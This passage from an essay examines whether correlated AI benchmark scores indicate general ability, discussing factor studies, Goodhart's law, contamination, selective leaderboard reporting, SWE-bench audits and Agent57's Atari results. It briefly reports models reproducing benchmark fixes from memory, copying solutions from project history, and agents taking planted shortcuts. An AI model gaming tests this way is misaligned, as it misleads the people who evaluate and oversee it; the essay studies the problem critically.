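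Later studies with different models have also found a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. They regard this partly as a defect, since it suggests that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing. Similarly, the general factor in a battery of tests gives us a reason to generalise from a few of them, but it also makes those few partly redundant.

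### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer tracked the factor over time using published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. For 19 models he had complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K for school word problems and MATH for competition problems), the programming test HumanEval, and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these results. Five tests that correlated as strongly as human tests do would give about 60%, so the small number of tests explains only part of the gap between the 90% and the human figure.

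He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period of release | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension may now separate models that search deeply for an answer from models that rely on broad recall. But the 64% figure is based on only four models. With so few, completely unrelated scores on four tests would typically give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance by chance. Krakauer treats the possible second dimension as a description that needs more data.

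He has better evidence for a smaller decline. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. He attributes this to developers taking different approaches, such as adding tools or specialising in code. Another explanation is that the tests had become too easy. The models' average score rose from 59% to 80% over the same periods, and as scores approach the maximum, real differences between models shrink and chance errors account for more of the remaining variation. With so few models, it is hard to distinguish between these explanations.

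Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the remaining correlations. Most were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Much of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The five tests had almost equal weights, so removing the first component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, and five sets of scores with that property correlate at −0.25 on average, whether or not there are trade-offs between abilities.

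After the subtraction, competition mathematics scores still correlated with graduate science scores (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). This suggests that there are smaller groups of related skills beneath the general factor, much as psychologists find in people.

### How many dimensions there are

The general factor explains less of the variance in studies with more varied tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the data behind the index captures only about half the variance, which is close to the human figure. Unlike the data in the studies above, these data cover tasks such as operating a computer, understanding video and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*. Every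 benchmark that contributes heavily to the component has a positive weight.

Epoch AI's second component had only borderline statistical significance. It separated models that were good at office work and computer use from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other work in which a model acts over many steps. Its models became very good at that work without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that specialising in one kind of work improves other abilities only to a limited extent.

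Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie AI test scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which analyses 421 model configurations, reports that the number of factors beyond the general one depends as much on the rule for deciding which to keep as on the data. It cites a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, and a 2026 study by Kearns that found a single factor accounting for 72% of the variance the tests share.

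A single test can measure more than one ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fits a statistical model to about 14 million answers from 1,000 models and concludes that two parts of MMLU, as its designers divided it, don't measure the same ability. This is compatible with the very high correlations that Ilić and Gignac found within MMLU, because distinct abilities can rise together as developers build larger models, just as height and weight rise together in growing children.

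### What inflates the correlations

Correlations between benchmark scores can mislead because they may reflect the models' release dates. Later models are much better than early ones at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among pupils aged five to fifteen because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

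Krakauer corrected for the trend over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks dropped from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Time therefore explains some of the general factor but not most of it, at least in these 19 models.

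Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a change of subject made little difference. But Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on when the models were released. Some benchmarks have results for models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only about a year of releases.

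Size can have the same effect as date. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A sample of both small and large models will show a stronger factor than a sample of similarly sized models.

Shared training data also makes the scores correlate. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more from that text will correctly answer more questions about history, chemistry and programming. Krakauer notes that this could produce positive correlations without any shared mechanism for solving problems. In Thomson's terms, the tests overlap because the same body of text covers the material in all of them.

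Developers' choices also make scores rise together. Companies know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and they work to improve on all of them in the same release. A company with more money and better engineers can raise many scores at once by working on each separately. The resulting correlation would reflect the company's resources as much as a general ability in the model.

The correlations also depend on which tests are included. Once leading models score nearly full marks on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers tend to stop reporting it. Including such a test weakens the correlations, because the small differences between scores are mostly noise. Dropping it leaves only tests on which newer models still outscore older ones, and scores on those tests are likely to rise and fall together.

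In all these studies, nearly every model is a language model meant for many uses. Epoch AI mentions AlphaGo, which played the board game go better than any person but could do nothing else. If researchers added a few hundred such specialized systems, the correlations would fall sharply. The general factor in current data partly reflects companies' finding it worthwhile to sell general-purpose models.

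### Tests that do not go along with the rest

Dhar and colleagues offer contrary evidence from Chollet's ARC puzzles, which ask the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their rankings on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. People did not necessarily prefer the models that did better on ARC. Those models also did not reliably do better on three practical tests, which covered science questions, extracting names and other details from text, and programming. They conclude that a test of intelligence can be a poor guide to general usefulness.

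This comparison is evidence against using any single hard test as a stand-in for the rest, but weaker evidence against a general factor. It relies on plotted trends, and human preference is an odd measure of breadth because people may vote for a pleasant tone or tidy layout. Low agreement between ARC and LMArena might therefore mean that LMArena is a poor measure of competence.

Haznitrama and colleagues reached similar results to Dhar and colleagues, but without relying on votes. They gave ten models adaptations of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, which involves completing a grid of shapes shown as an image, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, though for just six models. The weak correlation with standard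 benchmarks is more striking because psychologists value grids of this kind as a measure of reasoning about new problems.

With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so we know little about how visual reasoning relates to the general factor and shouldn't conclude that they are unrelated. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU, also from a small number of models. The strong Metaculus definition combines programming with the original MMLU, and we would expect scores on those to rise together if they behaved like students' marks in different school subjects.

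Language models' scores on different tests don't always rise and fall together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines eight benchmarks of safe behaviour in 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. These benchmarks measure behaviour more than ability, so the result doesn't contradict the studies of ability. It does mean that the strong general factor in those studies is a real finding rather than an automatic result of testing language models.

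### Why the correlation may not apply to a system built to pass

The studies suggest that an ordinary language model with high scores on several written tests will probably do better than most other models on another written test. They provide much less evidence about a set of tests that includes *Montezuma's Revenge* or the assembly of a model car, since none of them measured how performance on either task correlates with exam scores. Image tests are the closest to these tasks in the data, and the results there are mixed.

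The inference is even weaker for a system built to pass the tests. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73 among ordinary models. If a model scores two standard deviations above average on the first test, which puts it in about the top 2%, we would predict a score about one and a half standard deviations above average on the second. Now suppose a developer trains an average model on the first test until it reaches the same score. The earlier prediction doesn't apply, because the correlation came from models that reached their scores in another way. Training on the first test may raise that score without raising the second.

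When one test score rises, whether a second rises too depends on why the two were correlated. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve performance by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and models are good at many things because customers want them to be. A developer would find it hard to produce a false pass in the deep world, but could do so in the contingent world by spending enough to improve each tested ability.

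Epoch AI says benchmark scores would look much the same whether they rise together because of one underlying ability or because developers train models on many skills at once. It sees the specialisation of the Claude models as slight evidence for the second explanation, and developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries as somewhat stronger evidence. Neither is decisive, because specialised data might also improve other skills. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores still rise and fall with the others. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks qualify.

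Correlating scores across more models and benchmarks won't distinguish between the two possibilities. Researchers can learn more by training a system for one test and measuring how its performance on the others changes.

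## Experiments on training for the test

Training a system for a test can raise its score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, writing that statistical patterns tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". By the same reasoning, passing a battery of tests in mathematics, conversation and a video game might be good evidence of generality only until developers start working towards those passes.

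### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms behind the law, which often operate together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing high scorers when scores contain errors. In the simplest model, a score equals true ability plus random noise. A system with a very high score probably has high ability, but it was probably lucky too. If ability and luck vary equally, a system that scores two points above average is on average only one point above average in ability. This happens even if nobody tries to game the tests, so the first system to pass a four-test battery will tend to be less able than its scores imply.

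How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But if huge errors are common enough, ability can fall as scores rise among the very highest scorers. A file of memorized answers produces a huge error because it can take a system from no marks to full marks, so it threatens a battery of tests more than ordinary luck does.

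Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score moves outside the range in which people learned what it meant. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Universities learned what SAT scores predict by observing students who had worked through perhaps a few dozen practice tests. A system trained on millions of problems is so far outside that range that those students' results are a poor guide to what its score predicts.

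Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a score, or on one of its causes, and so changes how the score relates to the goal. Suppose pupils' marks on two tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that source of the correlation weakens, and a mark on one test predicts the other less well. Similarly, practice at choosing between listed answers might raise an AI system's scores on Winograd schemas and on examination questions without helping it play *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the crudest case, the teacher changes the marks. A developer who puts the test answers into the training data does nearly the same thing.

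Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A company that wanted to announce the first AGI would have a reason to prepare for the four listed tests and neglect everything else, even though forecasters chose those tests as signs of broader ability.

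### A school district that changed its test

In an early study of the effect, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues examined third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district in the United States where schools felt under pressure over their results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. The median school's mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the district switched, but had recovered by 1990.

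The recovery could mean that pupils had learned more mathematics or that teachers had learned what was in the new test. To find out which, Koretz and colleagues gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools in 1990. The table shows the results for the median school in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade, and a school year has ten months.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | Old test, 1990 | How far scores on the new test exceeded the old in 1990 |
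|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.83 | About 6 months |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.4 | None |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.4 | About 2 months |

The last column adjusts for the older test's easier national standards, so it can't be calculated directly from the other columns. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and the largest gap was more than three years. Reading fits the pattern less well because scores on the new test had barely risen since the switch, which left little gain to explain. The fall on the old reading test may also partly reflect a real decline.

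Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. Koretz and colleagues checked this by giving some of them a second version of the new test, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. The scores differed by no more than a month, so poor motivation is an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that pupils hadn't just learned particular questions, although extra practice could have hidden a small effect of either.

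The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. Because such questions may be harder for everyone, they used results from two other districts to put the scores on a common scale. Pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the official test. Their learning carried over fully to new questions of the same type, but only partly to the same mathematics in a different form.

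*Source of Lake Wobegon*, which criticises the claim that high stakes inflate scores, objects that this was a quasi-experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts saw taking part as politically risky, but the anonymity makes the result hard to check. The findings are also preliminary and cover one grade in one district. A change in the pupils is unlikely to explain them, since the ethnic make-up of the typical school hardly changed.

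### Contamination

Three practices can have similar effects on AI benchmarks. Contamination means that test items, or near copies, appear in a system's training data. Training on the test task means practising the kind of problem in the test without necessarily seeing its items. Selective reporting means testing many versions of a system and publishing only the best results. Researchers agree that training on the test's own items is wrong, but most developers regard practising the task as ordinary engineering.

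Contamination is hard to rule out. Developers often search for strings of words that the training data share with a test, but this misses paraphrased questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, notes that test content can also leak through other datasets derived from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared text, near duplicates and similar meaning. Even a perfect search of this kind would find only copied problems, so a developer could still train on new tasks of exactly the type that the benchmark contains without being detected.

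Outsiders who can't see the training data can write a new version of the test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. The new problems are similar to GSM8K's in the number of steps they need and the size of their answers.

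The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old in fifteen minutes. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, as did many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact wording tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests partial memorization, though it leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

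The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Their developers may have been more careful about their data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the old problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. A model with an inflated score could still have some skill. Phi-2 lost 6% on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

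These results are reassuring about memorization in 2024, but they don't rule out training on the test task. GSM1k is deliberately the same kind of test as GSM8K, so a model trained on a million similar word problems would do equally well on both. Similarly, pupils in Koretz's district did as well on the second version of their test as on the first.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 language models to measure the effect of practising a task. The models were tested on GSM8K and on MMLU, the multiple-choice dataset in the strong Metaculus definition. The study divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers had begun to report adding question-and-answer material to their training data. Among models trained with the same amount of computation,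 the newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model further on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal, some from the level of random guessing, while the newer ones gained little. Afterwards the two groups did not differ significantly on either benchmark.

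The newer models may have differed from the older ones in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that practice caused their lead. In a second experiment that changed only the practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of older models on the same task data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When the copies and the originals then received further practice, the difference disappeared.

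A third experiment varied the test format. HellaSwag is a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge is a set of grade-school questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Both normally use a "cloze" method, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models did no better than the older ones with this method, but they did much better when the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. When the researchers converted MMLU to the cloze method, the newer models' lead on it almost disappeared. That lead therefore came largely from being better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily from knowing more.

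The effect was large enough to change which models looked best. After equal practice, the average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. Since November 2023, developers had appeared to get better results from a given amount of computing, but equal practice reduced that apparent gain to about a sixth of its original size.

These models had at most 70 billion parameters and are now old. The researchers found a similar pattern on five harder benchmarks and in 36 models already tuned for instructions or chat, so it doesn't depend on one test or one type of model. People can still disagree about whether the higher scores were inflated. Someone who uses MMLU to measure knowledge across many fields, as the strong Metaculus definition does, has a strong reason to discount skill gained by practice, but someone who wants a system to answer multiple-choice questions has no reason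 to.

### Selective reporting

Developers can also raise their scores without further training by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called LMArena, using records of two million comparisons between models. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

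The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. If a company submits ten equally good versions, and the random errors in their ratings are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest rating will on average be about one and a half standard errors above the true value. With 27 versions, the excess is about two standard errors. In practice, some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real.

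Singh and colleagues also examined the advantage of having the Arena's data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received about 30%. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of Arena material in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena users can type whatever they like, so this suggests that preparing for the questions people tend to ask can raise a model's score even on a test that allows open-ended questions.

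Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and had complained to the organisers about how seldom those models appeared. The researchers disclosed this in the study. Their connection to Cohere is a reason to be cautious about their criticism of the organisers, but it matters less for the training experiment, which other researchers could repeat.

### Two coding benchmarks

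The small gaps that Zhang and colleagues found for leading models in 2024 did not guarantee small gaps for later models or on other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a system can repair real faults in open-source software, using tests that the system can't see. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats this reversal as the most visible case of a problem researchers had described for years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, so contamination affected models from three rival companies.

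The benchmark also had errors. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered 138 problems that models had often failed, about 28% of the set (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026), so this isn't the rate for the whole benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, software agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks flawed, while five experienced programmers who reviewed the same suspicious cases counted 249.

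In one flawed task, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test required two. A system that followed the instructions would fail, but one that remembered the original repair could pass, so a pass would suggest memorization. If 200 of the 731 tasks are flawed, only 72.6% are sound, so a system that scored 80.3% must have passed some flawed ones. It could have done so without memorizing them, because some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete work.

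Some models copied correct solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks from the project's record of past changes, so the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test in June 2026. Changing the test raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points in the firm's coding index, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI therefore had an interest in criticising the old test, but the firm had removed it before OpenAI published its audit.

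The audits weren't controlled experiments, and we can't tell from them how much of the rise to 80.3% came from better programming. They are relevant to Zhang and colleagues' question about why leading models had shown no gap on school arithmetic. By 2026, at least, it wasn't safe to assume that leading developers in general carefully excluded benchmark material from training data.

### Benchmarks that held up

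Image recognition offers contrary evidence. For about a decade, researchers tuned their models on the same two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, and many people suspected the models had adapted to those particular test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

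Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models finished in almost the same order as before. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new images was close to this line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that beat another by 10 points on the old images would beat it by about 11 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, a 10-point lead would grow to about 17. If later models owed their lead to fitting the old test images, that lead should have shrunk instead.

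Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder than the originals, despite their efforts to match the two sets. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original ImageNet test. If they are right, scores fell because the test had changed a little, and ten years of competition had produced real progress at classifying images.

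The website Kaggle runs machine-learning contests in which entrants can repeatedly check their models against a public test set. A large 2019 study by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), although in theory anyone who checks often enough will end up fitting the test. The 2025 paper examines a related problem, in which developers keep adjusting a model's settings to suit one set of data, and reports no harm from this in about 60% of the runs it analyses.

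These studies conflict with the language-model results less than they appear to. An entrant who checks a model against a hidden test learns only a score each time, which gives little information about individual items. The internet text used to train a language model, by contrast, may include the test's questions and answers. The image researchers also trained on shared datasets, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own training data and can add as much practice for a test as it likes. Reusing a hidden test therefore seems to distort scores much less than letting developers train on the test's contents or task.

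The stable model rankings on ImageNet are less reassuring for an AGI battery, because AGI batteries use fixed pass marks. The best model in the ImageNet study scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones. With a pass mark of 75%, it would have passed the first test and failed the second, even though the researchers had tried to match the two tests. A narrow pass on the question-answering part of the strong Metaculus definition could likewise depend on small decisions about which questions to include.

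### Preparing for every test on a list

Requiring a system to pass every test in a set makes the set at least as hard to game as its most resistant test, but preparing for several tests can still take little computing if they are written ones. The practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for MMLU and GSM8K took very little computing compared with the models' original training, and preparing for both roughly meant adding one small amount to another. Tests that differ more take more work to prepare for, and a single system may lose skills it learned for one test while training for the next. Nguyen lists this forgetting of earlier skills during retraining on new data as a known regularity of neural networks. Mixing practice for all the tests together is an obvious way to limit it.

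If a developer prepares a system thoroughly for three of four tests, most of the evidence for generality comes from the fourth. Readers of the results usually can't tell which tests the developer prepared for.

Developers can see from a published list what to practise. Under the conjunctive rule, a system that narrowly fails one test fails the whole battery, so developers have a reason to focus on whichever listed tests their system is failing. The rule doesn't reward abilities that aren't on the list. Developers may also prepare for some of the tests without caring about the battery, since one of them, MMLU, was among the most influential benchmarks from 2022 to 2024.

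### When teaching to the test is teaching

Preparing for a test can have wider benefits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers didn't ban the practice, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. If practising for a battery of tests also made a system better at many other things, passing them would still be evidence of breadth.

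There is some evidence that practice on one group of tests improves results on others. Training older models on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks raised their MMLU scores, and the same training removed the gap between older and newer models on HellaSwag. But the cloze results suggest that much of the improvement came from learning to answer in a particular format. A system could learn that from thousands of questions on dozens of subjects and be no better at a task without listed answers.

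None of these experiments trained a system on several very different tasks, such as conversation, mathematics and a game, and then measured whether it had improved at another task unlike any of them. That experiment matters most for judging a battery of tests. Improvement would support Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one ability governs very different tasks, while a lack of improvement would support its "contingent" world, in which skills are separate.

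Even without any transfer, the distinction would matter less if the list of tests were long enough. A developer who prepared a system for tests covering 80% of the work people care about would, for practical purposes, have built a broadly competent system, even if they only meant to pass the tests. A system prepared for only four tests would need a great deal of transfer to become general.

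## Systems that passed a whole battery and what they could not do

None of the experiments on training for tests followed a system through a whole battery and then tried it on something else, but the history of AI has some cases that come close. At least twice, researchers put together a set of tests to measure broad ability and competed on it for years, until their systems passed. We can look at what the winning systems could do outside those tests.

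### Fifty-seven games and a misleading average

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment to test general competency in AI systems. The software lets a system play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, by watching the screen and choosing joystick moves. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the games differ from one another, that people find them challenging, and that independent companies wrote them, so AI researchers couldn't design them to favour their own methods.

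A set of 57 games became the standard. To compare results across games with very different scoring, researchers convert each one to a human-normalized score:

normalized score = (system's score − random play's score) / (human score − random play's score)

Scores on the 57 Atari games are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the average human tester gets 100%. For years researchers mostly summarized a system by its mean or median over the games, and the results looked superb. This is compensatory scoring, because high scores on some games can make up for failures on others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean of 5,662% for MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans its moves with a learned model of the game. MuZero still fell short of the human level on six of the 57 games, and on some of those it learned nothing.

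| Game | Average human | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 16,927 | 4,549,994 | 300,510 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 0.4 | 2,624 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 0 | 9,352 |
| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 57 | 44,200 |
| *Skiing* | −4,337 | −29,968 | −4,203 |

MuZero's normalized score on *Beam Rider* was 27,469%, which alone adds about 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. A system that played *Beam Rider* this well and pressed buttons at random in the other 56 games would therefore have a mean nearly five times the human level. The median is harder to inflate, but it depends only on the middle of the range, so it would not change if the system did even worse on its six worst games.

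Badia and colleagues preferred to cap each game's score at 100% of the human score before averaging. Then a huge score on one game can't offset a failure on another, and a system averages 100% only if it at least matches the human score on every game. MuZero's capped mean was about 90%.

### What it took to pass all 57

Agent57, also from DeepMind, was the first reinforcement learning system to beat the human scores on all 57 games. Such systems try actions and strengthen those that lead to points, which made the last few games hard for two reasons. In *Montezuma's Revenge* a player may need hundreds of correct moves before scoring anything, so a system that follows only points has nothing to learn from. In *Skiing* the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but finds out only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which move was the mistake.

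Agent57 builds on an earlier system, Never Give Up, which dealt with the first difficulty by adding a reward for reaching new situations. Agent57 learns 32 strategies at once. Some favor novelty and give most weight to near-term rewards, while others favor points and give more weight to distant rewards. A selection mechanism tries the strategies and more often uses those that have recently scored well in the current game. Badia and colleagues also used separate neural networks for the points and the novelty reward, because the earlier shared network became unstable when one reward was much larger than the other.

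Most of these changes were made to fix a failure on a particular game. Never Give Up did no better than random play on *Surround*, and the separate networks fixed that. Looking very far ahead solved *Skiing* but damaged results elsewhere, so the selection mechanism chose how far ahead to look for each game. We would expect developers to work this way under a conjunctive rule. But the changes were more than patches, since the separate networks did not lower results on any of the ten hardest games and the selection mechanism also helped a different system.

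One learning method, with one set of settings, handled all 57 games, but it apparently trained a separate network for each. Badia and colleagues count the play needed for each game separately and describe the system as specialising in "the particular game it is learning". The result is therefore better described as 57 specialised networks produced by the same method. DeepMind's later system Gato differs in using a single network for Atari games and many other tasks.

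Agent57 also needed an enormous amount of practice. Machado and colleagues equate 200 million frames of play with about 38 days at normal speed. At that rate, Agent57 had played each game for about two and a half years by the time it had beaten an average player's score on 51 of them. It took longer than that to pass *Montezuma's Revenge*, and *Skiing* took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The weak Metaculus definition allows less than 100 hours on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is under 22 million frames. Agent57 needed more than 200 times as many to beat an average player's score.

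Later work greatly reduced the practice needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a newer system called MEME. On the first 12 games in alphabetical order, Agent57 was still below the human scores on nine after a billion frames, while MEME was above them on all 12 after 200 million. By Chollet's definition, MEME is much more intelligent than Agent57.

Some of the 57 passes were also by small margins relative to the uncertainty. Agent57 beat the human score on *Skiing* by 134 points with an uncertainty of about 608, and on *Private Eye* by about 10,000 with an uncertainty of about 30,000. Badia and colleagues used the highest average score reached during training, and Machado and colleagues had already warned that such a peak overstates how well a system plays. When a system must pass all 57 tests, a little luck on two or three games decides whether it succeeds or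 falls just short.

Besides the Atari games, the only environment in the 2020 Agent57 paper is an empty room, 15 squares by 15, where a player looks for a coin. Badia and colleagues used it to check one part of the design, again after training on it. Nothing suggests that a network trained on *Skiing* could read a sentence, or even play *Pong*. If the 57 games had been drawn at random from everything people do, passing them all would have let us rule out a failure rate above about 5%. Agent57's true failure rate over such tasks must be close to 100%, which shows that the bound depends much more on random sampling than on the number of tests.

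In 2020, Agent57 beat people at 57 varied video games, which would have been a clear false pass for anyone who had defined AGI that way. Badia and colleagues did not claim that it was AGI. They called it the most general system *for those games*, which seems right. The games were meant to test whether a learning method works without adjustments for each task, and the pass is real evidence on that question.

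### High scores from memorized moves

Even as a test of playing games, the Atari suite had a weakness that Agent57's pass does not resolve. Each game starts in the same state, and because the console has no source of randomness, the same sequence of moves always has the same result. A system can therefore score well by memorizing a good sequence and replaying it, without learning how to respond to the screen. The memorized sequence is like Block's table of conversations, but small enough to build.

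Machado and colleagues built such a system, called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each one earned, replays the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move in case it leads to a higher score. In an earlier study that used a different procedure, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, "sticky actions", adds a 25% chance at each step that the game ignores the new move and repeats the last one. A player watching the screen can correct for this, but a memorized sequence soon goes wrong. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen.

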